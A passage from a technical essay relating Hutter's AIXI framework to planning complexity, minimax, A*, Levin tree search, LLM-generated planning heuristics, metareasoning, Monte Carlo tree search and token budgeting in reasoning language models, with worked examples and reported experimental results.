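Kim and Lee remove the assumption by making the agent act at random with a small fixed probability. The agent then occasionally opens the door and takes the prize, and ζ learns to predict this. Because the agent never stops making random moves, it only gets within some ε of the optimum. A guarantee this strong requires some randomness. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, eventually comes within ε of the optimum in every computable environment if ε is below 1/4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

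Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, predicts its future reward directly, but it learns the total reward over the next $H$ cycles only after those cycles have passed. It therefore rotates among several predictors, each of which makes a new prediction only after the result of its last one is known.

By the theorem, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 gets within 0.1 of the optimum if it acts at random once in 10,000 cycles, predicts its reward over the next 917 cycles and distinguishes 10,000 levels of reward. The theorem does not bound how long the predictors take to become accurate.

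For both agents, the proofs assume that the predictor covers the agent's own behaviour, which is circular because that behaviour depends on the predictor. The usual solution is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. It answers randomly when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* applies this solution to Self-AIXI.

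Giving up lookahead has another drawback when an agent learns from someone else's behaviour. Suppose the record comes from a person who opened the door often but took the prize only one time in ten. AIQI would learn that opening the door leads to an average reward of 0.1, and would choose the safe reward of 0.3. AIXI would learn from the same record that taking the prize earns 1, and would plan to open the door and take it. AIXI can learn good behaviour from another policy's history whenever any agent can. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI fails to do so in some classes of environments where another agent succeeds.

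Catt and colleagues give a practical reason for replacing lookahead with a learned policy. The policy stores previous calculations, which a planner throws away when it starts again after each observation. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

### The complexity of planning

Hutter remarks that the assumption of a completely known, deterministic environment has "trivialized everything". Classical planners make this assumption, but planning is still computationally very hard.

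Classical planning problems are hard because they describe the world compactly. A problem with 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states, so a table for Bellman's equation would need more than a billion entries per step. The solution can also be very long. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, is easy to describe for 30 disks, but its shortest solution takes 1,073,741,823 moves. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a classical plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

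If the states are few enough to list, the difficulty of planning depends on what the agent can observe. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis worked out the main cases in 1987 for horizons with no more steps than there are states.

| What the agent observes | What it has to find | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| The current state | A policy that depends on the state | Polynomial time |
| Nothing | A fixed sequence of actions | NP-complete |
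| Partial information about the state | A policy that depends on the history | PSPACE-complete |

With two actions, two possible observations and ten steps, there are 1,024 fixed action sequences but 2¹⁰²³ policies that depend on the history. Expectimax finds the best policy without listing them all, by examining about a million possible histories. Each additional step multiplies the number of histories by the number of actions times the number of possible observations. That factor is four here, but for an agent with a camera the number of possible observations alone is enormous.

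Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide in general whether some plan reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold when the agent cannot fully observe the state and the number of steps is unlimited. This holds even if there are finitely many states and the agent knows all the probabilities. AIμ remains computable in such environments because it plans only to a finite horizon.

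## Heuristic search and game playing

Planning problems grow so quickly that classical AI programs rarely examine every possible course of events. They look at promising moves first and skip those that cannot affect the result. Hutter's inventory assigns both game playing and heuristic search to expectimax. A theorem about AIμ supports this link for game playing, but the link for heuristic search is only an analogy. A different algorithm connects search and probability more exactly.

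### Minimax as a special case of AIμ

In a game such as chess, whatever one player gains the other loses. Let $V$ be the final result for the first player, for example 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The minimax strategy picks the move with the best result on the assumption that the opponent always gives the reply that is worst for the first player. In a game of $n$ rounds with moves $a_k$ and replies $o_k$, the move in round $k$ is

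$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\min_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_n}\min_{o_n}V(a_1o_1\ldots a_no_n)$$

To get this from AIμ, Hutter lets the environment make the opponent's moves. It gives a reward of $V$ at the end of the game and 0 before that. The opponent is itself a minimax player, so μ gives probability 1 to the reply that is worst for the agent and 0 to every other reply. In the last round, expectimax averages over the replies, but only one term of the sum is not zero, and that term is the smallest value of $V$:

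$$\max_{a_n}\sum_{o_n}\mu(o_n\mid h_{<n}a_n)\,V(a_1o_1\ldots a_no_n)=\max_{a_n}\min_{o_n}V(a_1o_1\ldots a_no_n)$$

One round earlier, the opponent picks the reply that minimizes this value, so the sum again reduces to a minimum. Repeating this argument for each earlier round, back to round $k$, turns the whole expectimax formula into minimax if the agent's horizon reaches the end of the game.

Suppose the agent makes one move, A or B, and the opponent makes one reply, c or d. The numbers under the replies are the agent's final scores.

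| Agent's move | Reply c | Reply d | Value against a perfect opponent | Value against a random opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 0 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 2 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 |

AIμ plays B against the perfect opponent, as minimax does, and A against the random one. If the opponent finds the better reply with probability $p$, A has expected value $5-4p$ and B has expected value $3-p$, so A is the better move when $p$ is below 2/3.

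Hutter therefore built the assumption of a perfect opponent into μ. Defining μ requires working out the minimax reply in every position, and the agent's minimax play follows from that. The reduction is correct, but it leaves out one of the main reasons for playing minimax, which is that it needs no assumption about the opponent. Move B guarantees a score of at least 2 against anyone. An agent that assumed the worst over a set of possible opponents, like the pessimistic agents that use the Choquet integral, would play B because of this guarantee, but AIμ has only one distribution.

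The reduction also doesn't specify how to find the minimax move quickly. Chess programs traditionally used alpha–beta pruning, which skips replies that cannot change the decision. If a program has found that B is worth 2 and then finds that reply d to A leads to 1, it can reject A without examining reply c. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore calculated the possible savings in 1975. With 35 legal moves in each position, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 1,500,625 final positions, but alpha–beta needs only 2,449 if it always tries the best move first. The full search and alpha–beta choose moves of the same value, so AIμ provides no basis for preferring the faster method.

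### What Hutter expects of AIXI

The theorem covers only AIμ, which knows the rules and the opponent, whereas AIXI has to learn both. Hutter describes how it might do so but calls the discussion "rather informal", because game playing is nearly as complex as AI in general and quantitative results are hard to get.

A single game gives the agent only one informative reward, which comes too late to be useful, so the agent has to play many games. At first it makes many illegal moves. If each one ends the game as a loss, it soon learns which moves are legal. Next it learns to recognise lost positions and the positions that lead to them, and so holds out longer. At some point it wins by luck, or guesses from the symmetry of the game that checkmating the opponent earns a reward. Hutter expects that once it knows all the rules, it will "right away reason that playing minimax is best".

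This last step needs more than the rules, which determine which replies are legal and who has won, but not which reply the opponent will choose. An agent that knows every number in the table above but thinks the opponent replies at random should still play A. AIXI also needs evidence about the opponent's strength, which it can get only from earlier games. Hutter counts this sensitivity to the opponent as an advantage, since the agent should be able to detect and exploit a weak player's mistakes.

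That seems likely, but nobody has bounded the number of games it would take. The convergence theorem for ξ covers only the moves the agent makes, so ξ's predictions of a perfect opponent's replies to other moves could stay wrong. Hutter expects that a game like chess would in practice need more feedback than wins and losses. A teacher could grade each move, calling about half of them good, because a yes-or-no grade conveys the most information when both answers are equally likely. The teacher could also show the agent examples of good moves.

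### A* and admissible heuristic functions

Many search problems have no opponent and no chance events. The program knows the rules and has to find a path from a start to a goal, preferably the cheapest. The standard algorithm is A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. For each state $n$ that it has reached but not yet explored, A* computes

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to $n$, and the heuristic function $h(n)$ is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. A* always expands the state with the lowest $f$, which means that it generates the states one action away. It stops when the state it is about to expand is a goal.

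A heuristic function is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining distance to the goal. On a road map, the straight-line distance to the destination is admissible because no road is shorter than a straight line. Suppose a driver can go 1 km to town A and then 5 km to the destination, or 2 km to town B and then 3 km. The straight-line distances to the destination are 4.5 km from A and 2 km from B, both less than the remaining distances by road.

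A* computes $f(A)=1+4.5=5.5$ and $f(B)=2+2=4$, so it expands B first. It then reaches the destination with $f=2+3=5$, which is lower than 5.5, so it returns the route through B without expanding A. With $h=0$ everywhere, it would have expanded both towns. If the estimate for B had been 10 km, $f(B)$ would have been 12, and A* would have returned the 6 km route through A.

With an admissible heuristic function, this mistake is impossible. Let $C^*$ be the cost of the cheapest path and $h^*(n)$ the true remaining cost from $n$. Suppose that A* is about to return a path that costs more than $C^*$. It has then not followed the cheapest path to its end, so some state on that path is still waiting. Take the first such state, $n$, which A* has reached at the lowest possible cost. Then

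$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)\le g(n)+h^*(n)=C^*$$

so $n$ has a lower $f$ than the goal that A* was about to return, and A* would have expanded $n$ first.

A common way to get an admissible heuristic function is to drop some of the problem's restrictions and use the length of the shortest solution to the easier problem. The 24-puzzle has 24 numbered tiles and one gap on a 5 × 5 board, and a move slides a tile into the gap. If tiles could slide over each other, each would need only as many moves as its horizontal plus vertical distance from its place. The sum of these distances is quick to compute and never exceeds the minimum number of moves needed to solve the real puzzle.

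### Is ξ a heuristic for μ?

Hutter writes that ξ "could be interpreted as a heuristic for μ". But a program with enough time could compute $h^*$ from the rules, whereas it could not determine μ without further observations, however long it ran.

An agent that knows the rules of the 24-puzzle knows the true environment μ, so it doesn't need the mixture ξ to represent uncertainty. A good heuristic function is still just as useful, because the puzzle has about 7.8 × 10²⁴ reachable positions. The choice of admissible heuristic affects how long A* takes but not the length of the solution it returns, whereas a different prior can change which action AIXI chooses.

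Hutter's own examples of function minimisation show the same difference. In the travelling salesman problem, anyone with the map can compute the length of a tour, so a prior adds nothing. Hutter's "overkill" remark was about this case, in which using AIXI replaces an NP-complete problem with an uncomputable model. At the other extreme, an agent might have to produce paintings that a particular person likes. The agent has no program for this person's taste, so it can only show paintings and observe the reaction. It therefore needs a prior over possible tastes, and Hutter expects a computable approximation of AIXI to provide a real solution.

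Treating $h(n)$ as the agent's belief about $h^*(n)$ to preserve the analogy would make the agent uncertain about something that follows from rules it already knows. That reasonably describes a program with limited time, but AIXI is logically omniscient and so is never uncertain in this way.

### Levin tree search

A probability distribution over the agent's own actions, rather than over environments, can guide search in a known problem. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) introduces Levin tree search, an algorithm based on this idea. It adapts Leonid Levin's 1973 method for searching through programs.

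The algorithm assumes a deterministic problem and takes a policy π, which gives a probability to each action in each situation. A node $n$ of the search tree is a sequence of actions. Its depth $d(n)$ is the number of actions in the sequence, and $\pi(n)$ is the product of their probabilities. Levin tree search expands nodes in increasing order of

$$\frac{d(n)}{\pi(n)}$$

A search that always tries the most probable sequence first may never find a solution. Suppose the first move leads to a left or a right branch, each with probability 1/2. The left branch is an endless corridor with only one way forward, so every node in it has probability 1/2. If the solution is in the right branch, two moves from the start and with probability 1/4, the search continues down the corridor forever. If the search instead ranks nodes by depth divided by probability, lowest first, the solution has a value of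 8 and the corridor's nodes have values of 2, 4, 6 and so on, so the search leaves the corridor after at most four steps.

Let $n^*$ be a solution. Levin tree search reaches it after at most $1+d(n^*)/\pi(n^*)$ expansions. To prove this, consider all nodes whose cost is no higher than that of $n^*$. Costs never fall from one node to the next along a path, so these nodes form a tree with the same root. Every node except the root lies on the path to some leaf of this tree, and the path to a leaf $n$ contains $d(n)$ nodes besides the root. The number $N$ of nodes in the tree therefore satisfies

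$$N\le 1+\sum_{\text{leaves }n}d(n)=1+\sum_{\text{leaves }n}\pi(n)\,\frac{d(n)}{\pi(n)}\le 1+\frac{d(n^*)}{\pi(n^*)}\sum_{\text{leaves }n}\pi(n)\le 1+\frac{d(n^*)}{\pi(n^*)}$$

The second inequality holds because no leaf costs more than $n^*$. The last one holds because no leaf's action sequence is the beginning of another's, so the leaves' probabilities add up to at most 1.

The bound depends heavily on the policy. The next table shows the bound for a problem with four actions in each state and a solution ten moves deep.

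| Probability of the right move | Probability of the whole solution | Maximum number of expansions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 each time (uniform policy) | 0.00000095 | 10,485,761 |
| 0.5 each time | 0.00098 | 10,241 |
| 0.9 each time | 0.35 | 30 |
| 0.9 nine times and 0.01 once | 0.0039 | 2,582 |

One badly misjudged move multiplies the bound by almost 90, but the search will still succeed eventually as long as the policy gives that move a nonzero probability.

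AIXI's prior has a similar role in the bound on its prediction errors, but a low prior weight loosens that bound much less. The error bound grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$, where $w$ is the environment's prior weight, whereas the bound on search time is proportional to $1/\pi$. A prior weight of $2^{-100}$ still keeps the total squared error below 70, but if a solution has that probability, the bound on search time exceeds 10³⁰ expansions. This is one reason an agent can be efficient with data yet impractically slow. Laurent Orseau and Levi Lelis proved in 2021 that for any policy there are sets of problems on which every algorithm needs on the order of $d/\pi$ expansions in the worst case, so a better search order would not remove the difficulty.

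The bound depends on the probability of a single solution, which is a drawback when a problem has many solutions. Suppose that 1,000 sequences of ten moves all solve a problem, each with probability 1/10,000. Levin tree search may need 100,001 expansions. Sampling sequences from the policy succeeds one time in ten, so it takes at most about 100 expansions on average, but it requires a depth limit. Orseau and colleagues gave a version that works without a known limit by restarting with varying depths, though its bound is larger by a logarithmic factor.

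### Learning the policy

Since the bound measures how good a policy is, a program can learn by making the bound small on problems it has already solved. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, did this with many simple predictors, each based on only a small part of the situation, such as a few squares near the player. The program multiplies their probabilities for each action and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. If there is a wall in the way, one predictor can rule out the move by giving it a probability near zero, even if the others rate all moves equally. With this kind of policy the bound is a convex function of the parameters, so standard optimisation methods can find the best parameters for a given set of solutions, which is not guaranteed with neural networks.

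Orseau and colleagues tested the method on Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes to marked places; The Witness, a puzzle about separating coloured squares with a line; and the 24-puzzle. The program trained on 50,000 problems of each type. It began with a small search budget, learned from the problems it solved and then retried the rest.

| Problem | Policy | Solved | Average expansions | Average time |
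|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Context models | 100% | 2,132 | 0.12 s |
| Sokoban | Neural network | 100% | 2,640 | 19.5 s |
| The Witness | Context models | 100% | 103 | 0.009 s |
| The Witness | Neural network | 100% | 520 | 3.2 s |
| 24-puzzle | Context models | 100% | 5,667 | 0.24 s |
| 24-puzzle | Neural network | 0.9% | 39,006 | 31.1 s |

The context models also solved all 3,332 problems in a harder Sokoban set, where the best earlier result was 97.3%. On Rubik's cube they needed 498 expansions on average, compared with about 600,000 for DeepCubeA, an earlier system based on a neural network. But their solutions averaged 81.7 quarter turns, compared with 21.5 for DeepCubeA, which looks for nearly shortest solutions. Levin tree search guarantees a bound on search time but not solution quality. A* with an admissible heuristic function guarantees an optimal solution but not a bound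 on search time.

The policy can also come from a language model. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies Levin tree search to a tree whose branches are the model's possible next steps in solving a problem, and the same bound holds.

### Restarting the search from promising states

In Levin tree search, early moves to which the policy gave low probability continue to slow the search even after it has made obvious progress. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, December 2024) introduced a variant that in effect starts a new search at every node it visits. A function called the rerooter gives each node a weight, and each search gets a share of the time proportional to the weight of its starting node.

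The paper's first example is a tree with two branches at every node and a single solution at depth 100. The solution lies below one of 1,000 marked nodes at depth 50, and the program can recognise a marked node only on reaching it. Levin tree search with a uniform policy needs at least 2⁹⁹ expansions in the worst case, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Finding all the marked nodes first and then searching below each one takes about 2 × 10¹⁸. Rerooting achieves a similar saving if the rerooter gives weight only to the root and the marked nodes. With $q$ well-placed restarts, rerooting can at best reduce a search time of $T$ to about $q\,T^{1/q}$, apart from a constant factor. For $T=10^{12}$ and $q=4$, that expression equals 4,000.

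Too many misleading marks can cancel the gain, and if there are infinitely many, the search may never find the solution. Orseau and colleagues prevent this by reducing the weights as the marks accumulate. The search is then slower than ordinary Levin tree search by at most a logarithmic factor.

The 2024 work left open where the weights should come from. Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, computed them from a learned heuristic function. Apart from the root, which has a weight of 1, a node $n$ gets the weight

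$$w(n)=\exp\Bigl(-\alpha\,\frac{h(n)}{h(n_1)}\Bigr)$$

where $n_1$ is the root and α controls how strongly the search favours nodes that seem close to the goal. With α = 5, a node whose estimated remaining cost is a tenth of the root's gets about seven times the weight of a node whose estimate is half the root's. This is a precise way to turn a heuristic function into something like a probability distribution, but the distribution is over places to spend computing time. It expresses no uncertainty about the rules.

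Tuero and colleagues also tried a hybrid that gives extra weight to nodes in small, newly discovered regions of the state space. They compared both versions with ordinary Levin tree search and with weighted A*, which multiplies $h$ by 1.5 and so no longer guarantees an optimal path. In BoulderDash the player collects diamonds and keys, and in CraftWorld the player makes items from raw materials. The last domain is a grid version of the travelling salesman problem where any complete tour is a solution. The numbers are average expansions on new problems.

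| Domain | Levin tree search | Rerooting with a heuristic function | Hybrid rerooting | Weighted A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoulderDash | 195,451 | 92 | 93 | 481 |
| CraftWorld | 306,224 | 2,515 | 1,348 | 1,888 |
| Sokoban | 1,914 | 2,627 | 1,736 | 1,201 |
| Grid salesman | 217 | 55 | 56 | 180,381 |

Levin tree search solved only 10 of the 100 BoulderDash problems, while in every other entry, all the problems were solved. Some of the gaps are large because methods that did not complete their training had learned little. Sokoban is the exception to the general pattern. The heuristic version of rerooting did worse there than no rerooting, and weighted A* did best.

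### Heuristics written by language models

For decades, experts designed heuristic functions by hand. Some are specific to one domain, such as Sokoban, and others work for any classical planning problem. The best-known general heuristic, FF, estimates the cost of a plan by assuming that actions never make a true fact false. For example, after a truck drives from the depot to the farm, FF treats it as being in both places.

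Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had language models write heuristic functions. For each of eight domains, a model wrote 25 Python programs from a description of the rules and some examples, and the researchers kept the one that did best on training tasks. The functions written by DeepSeek R1 solved 373 of 720 new tasks, while the FF heuristic solved 243 in the same planner. The best of six standard heuristics in a much faster C++ planner solved 324. In Floortile, however, where robots paint a grid, R1's functions solved 4 of 90 tasks and FF solved 10.

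Every plan was valid, because the search algorithm applies the real rules and the heuristic function only affects the order in which it looks at states. But the functions are not admissible. The one for Blocksworld, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks, adds 1 for each misplaced block and 2 for each block on top of it. For a single stack of ten misplaced blocks, the estimate is 100 actions, although 40 are always enough.

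Testing can't establish that a heuristic function is admissible, because the property has to hold in every state of every possible task. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol write each heuristic function together with a proof, which the proof checker Lean verified. The proofs establish two simpler properties. The estimate must be 0 at every goal, and it must be consistent, meaning that for an action of cost $c$ from state $s$ to state $s'$,

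$$h(s)\le c+h(s')$$

No action can then reduce the estimate by more than the action costs. The estimate has to fall to 0 by the end of any plan, so at the start it cannot be higher than the plan's total cost.

The function for Miconic, a domain about a passenger lift, is $2W+R+F$, where $W$ is the number of passengers still waiting, $R$ is the number in the lift, and $F$ is the number of other floors where the lift still has to stop. Each waiting passenger has to board and leave, each passenger in the lift only has to leave, and each move reaches at most one of the required floors. Suppose the lift is on floor 1 with a passenger for floor 5, and two people on floor 3 want to go to floor 7. The estimate is 4 + 1 + 3 = 8, which is also the minimum number of actions needed if the lift can travel between any two floors in one action.

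The proofs may use assumptions about a domain that its formal rules don't state, and the planner checks these before it searches. One check exposed an error in a competition's training set, which listed a tile as both occupied and clear. With its proved heuristics, LeanPlan found optimal plans for 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. In three domains that had not been public before the experiments, LeanPlan solved 67 of 270 tasks and Scorpion solved 51.

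These results fit Hutter's guess that a learning system might come up with methods its designers left out. However, the language models were prompted to write functions that save search time, which has no value for AIXI because its definition puts no limit on computation. A more accurate heuristic function can also slow the search if it takes too long to compute. If it reduces expansions to a tenth but makes each one 20 times slower, the search takes twice as long.

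Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, accounted for this trade-off when they had language models write general heuristic functions. The models repeatedly rewrote C++ programs, and an archive kept the best program for each combination of accuracy and speed. On eight domains not used during evolution, the best evolved heuristic solved more tasks than any hand-made heuristic in the comparison. Evolution worked better when it started from a function that gives almost no guidance than from the FF heuristic, even though one of the successful programs was a variant of FF.

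## Deciding which computations are worth doing

Search methods can follow from decision theory only if thinking uses up a limited resource, such as time on a chess clock. The agent can then treat a step of computation like any other action and decide whether it is worth the resources it uses. Researchers call this metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. The statistician I. J. Good proposed it for chess programs in 1968, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned it into working search algorithms in the late 1980s.

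### The value of a computation

Let $b$ be the agent's current beliefs about how good its actions are, and let $b'$ be its beliefs after a computation $c$. The value of the computation is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbf{E}_{b'}\Bigl[\max_a\mathbf{E}[U(a)\mid b']\Bigr]-\max_a\mathbf{E}[U(a)\mid b]-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

The first term is the expected utility of the action the agent will choose after the computation, and the second is the expected utility of the action it would choose now. If no possible result would change the choice, the two terms are equal and the computation is not worth doing.

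Suppose a program is given the probability that move A wins but has no information about move B, so it treats every winning probability for B as equally likely. It can simulate games that follow move B. After $s$ wins in $n$ simulations, it estimates B's winning probability as $(s+1)/(n+2)$, which is 1/2 before any simulations, 2/3 after one win and 1/3 after one loss.

| | A wins with probability 0.6 | A wins with probability 0.7 |
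|---|---|---|
| Choice without a simulation | A, worth 0.6 | A, worth 0.7 |
| Choice after a simulated win | B, worth 0.667 | A, worth 0.7 |
| Choice after a simulated loss | A, worth 0.6 | A, worth 0.7 |
| Expected worth after one simulation | 0.633 | 0.7 |
| Gain before subtracting the cost | 0.033 | 0 |

If A wins with probability 0.6, the simulation is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.033. If A wins with probability 0.7, a single simulation cannot change the choice, but two wins in a row would raise the estimate for B to 0.75. A program that runs a second simulation only if the first is a win has a 1/3 chance of switching to B, which gains 0.05, and it runs 1.5 simulations on average. This plan is worthwhile if each simulation costs less than about 0.011.

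The formula above treats each computation as the last one, so it does not account for this plan. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) give the fuller definition, which assumes the agent continues to compute optimally after $c$ and includes the resources used by those later computations. Russell and Wefald used the simpler version in an Othello program in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, although they showed that its assumption does not hold in general.

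Alpha–beta pruning follows from the definition. The replies it skips cannot change the choice, so examining them is not worth any positive cost.

However, penalizing computation is not enough to derive such methods from AIXI, because a logically omniscient agent would never choose a penalized computation. The agent must also be uncertain about things that follow from what it knows. Metareasoning programs usually represent this uncertainty by treating the result of a computation as a random draw from some distribution.

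### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, described deliberation as a Markov decision process. A state is the list of results so far. In each state the agent can run another computation, at a cost of $c$, or stop and act. When it stops, it receives the expected utility of the action that looks best. If $\mu_i$ is the estimated utility of action $i$ and $N$ is the number of computations, the agent maximises

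$$\mathbf{E}\bigl[\max_i\mu_i-cN\bigr]$$

An optimal agent can always stop immediately, and no amount of thinking can be worth more than perfect information, so its expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by $c$. In the example with A at 0.6, learning B's exact winning probability would be worth 0.08. If $c = 0.01$ for each simulation, the optimal policy runs at most 8 simulations on average.

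For a choice between a known probability λ and a completely unknown one, Hay and colleagues also proved that at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)/c-3$ simulations are worth running, whatever their results. The limit is 21 in this case, and it exists because each new result shifts the estimate less than the one before.

Hay and colleagues found one such problem with no absolute limit on how many simulations the optimal policy may run. Move A wins with probability 1/2, and move B wins with probability 1/3 or 2/3, both equally likely. A simulated win for B doubles the odds that B's probability is 2/3 and a simulated loss halves them, so a win and a loss cancel out. If each simulation lowers utility by 0.005, the optimal policy continues until wins and losses differ by two. From a tie, the next two simulations lead back to a tie with probability 4/9.

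The program has a probability of about 0.0007 of still being at a tie after 18 simulations. At that point, it has lost 0.09 in utility from simulating, more than the 0.083 that perfect information was worth at the start. It should still continue, because its beliefs are the same as at the beginning and it cannot recover the lost utility. If wins and losses alternated forever, it would never reach a decision. This has probability 0, so the optimal policy stops with probability 1, but the number of simulations it may run has no upper limit.

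### Monte Carlo tree search and UCT

Monte Carlo tree search chooses moves by playing many simulated games from the current position. Each simulation follows the tree of positions built so far, adds a new position, and plays on from there using a quick method, often random moves. The program then updates the average result of every move on the path. After the last simulation, it plays the move that did best.

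The most common rule for steering these simulations is UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced in 2006. In position $s$, the simulation takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$\hat Q(s,a)+C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the move's average result so far, $N(s)$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, $N(s,a)$ is the number that took this move, and $C$ is a constant. The second term favours moves with few simulations. For example, suppose $C=1$, one move averages 0.6 over 80 simulations, and another averages 0.5 over 20. Their scores are about 0.94 and 1.18, so UCT tries the second move.

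The rule comes from bandit problems, where a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to lose as little as possible while finding the best one. UCT treats every position in the tree as a separate bandit problem. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root goes to 0 as the number of simulations grows. In random game trees with $B$ moves per position and depth $D$, UCT needed on the order of $B^{D/2}$ simulations to find the right move, much like alpha–beta.

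Hay and colleagues object that choosing simulations is not a bandit problem. A gambler pays for every pull of a bad machine, but simulated defeats do a program no harm because only its final move counts. In the example with A at exactly 0.6, simulating A is useless because its value is already known. A gambler who found B to be worse would still play A most of the time to collect its payouts. Bandit rules also give no reason to stop, since they are designed for a gambler who plays forever.

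In statistics, a selection problem is the task of gathering evidence about several options and then picking one. John Gittins showed in the 1970s that, in a standard class of bandit problems, a player can do best by scoring each machine on its own record alone and always playing the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues proved that this method can fail for selection problems, which are harder than bandit problems in that respect.

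Which move an agent should examine first can depend on the value of the alternatives. In one example, move A is worth −1.5 or 1.5, move B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and move C has a known value. The two possible values of A are equally likely, as are those of B, and finding out the true value of either one subtracts 0.2 from the result. If C is worth 0, examining A first gives an expected net result of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for examining B first. If C is worth 1, examining B first is better, with an expected net result of 1.20 compared with 1.14.

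Hay and colleagues had no prior over the values of Go moves, so they used upper bounds on the value of information that hold for any distribution of results between 0 and 1. They modified Pachi, a strong Go program, to choose simulations by these bounds at the root and by UCT everywhere else. The program stopped early when further simulations seemed worth too little, and saved the unused ones for later moves. On a 9 × 9 board with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of games against the UCT version. This was partly due to the stopping rule, whose threshold they had tuned in test games. Domshlak and Feldman also argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best method for choosing moves one at a time.

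### Computations below the root

In tree search, a computation can be useful even if it doesn't change the next move, because it can improve a later choice. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) illustrates this with two rooms, one with two boxes and the other with five, where each box holds an unknown amount of money. A visitor chooses a room, then opens one box in it and keeps the money.

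Suppose the amounts are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. If the visitor must choose a box blindly, both rooms are worth 50. If the visitor can look inside all the boxes after entering a room, the expected maximum is about 67 in the first room and 83 in the second. Sezener and Dayan call the value without further information the static value and the value with full information the dynamic value. An agent that will think more before its later choices should value each action somewhere between the two.

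Sezener and Dayan define the value of a computation as the expected increase in the highest static or dynamic value. An older definition compares the new best action with the old one after updating the values of both. With static values, the older definition counts only changes to the next action, so an agent may stop thinking even though it could still improve its later choices. Sezener and Dayan proved that an agent using their definition finds the best action if it computes for long enough, which the older definition with static values does not guarantee.

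Sezener and Dayan tested the method on random decision trees with 128 leaves and at most 128 simulations. The static version did best when similar leaves had similar values, a pattern the other methods could not exploit. When the leaves were unrelated, it only matched a Bayesian variant of UCT. In peg solitaire, the static version did best when few simulations were allowed, and the dynamic version equalled the best of the other methods when many were allowed. Sezener and Dayan concede that calculating the values of computations may be worthwhile only if each simulation takes a lot of computation.

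### Reasoning language models

A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers has to make the same trade-off. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models with a reward based on the value of computation. For a question $x$ with the correct answer $y$, a chain of reasoning $z$ earns

$$\log\pi(y\mid z,x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\,\ell(z)$$

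where π is the model's probability for the answer, $\ell(z)$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the chain, and γ sets the price of each token. The model generated four chains per question, and the researchers trained it on those with above-average rewards. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then used 146 tokens per answer, compared with 215 after training that rewarded only correct answers. Its accuracy was about the same, at 63.5% and 61.9%.

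This reward measures the value of reasoning in hindsight, because it uses the correct answer. The model has to learn to predict from the question alone whether reasoning will help. De Sabbata and colleagues found that the model shortened its reasoning more on easy questions than on hard ones.

Models without such training can be poor at dividing their effort. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven DeepSeek and Qwen models on exams in which 5, 10 or 20 questions shared one token budget. The models spent almost no more effort on questions worth more points, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.11. They mostly worked through the questions in the order given. On 20-question exams, all seven scored lower than when each question had its own equal share of the budget, by 5 points on average. Telling the models to plan ahead spread their effort over more questions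 but did not direct it towards the ones worth more points.

An explicit step for choosing what to think about can improve an agent's results. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent with such a step, and adding the step improved results in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across four benchmarks and three frontier models. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes measuring the value of a model's additional reasoning by randomly varying the token budget for the same question.

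In most of this work, computation improves the output of a fixed model. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) studies a computationally demanding step that adds a new family of hypotheses, which benefits all remaining rounds. AIXI never has to decide whether to take such a step because its mixture contains every computable environment from the start.

### The regress

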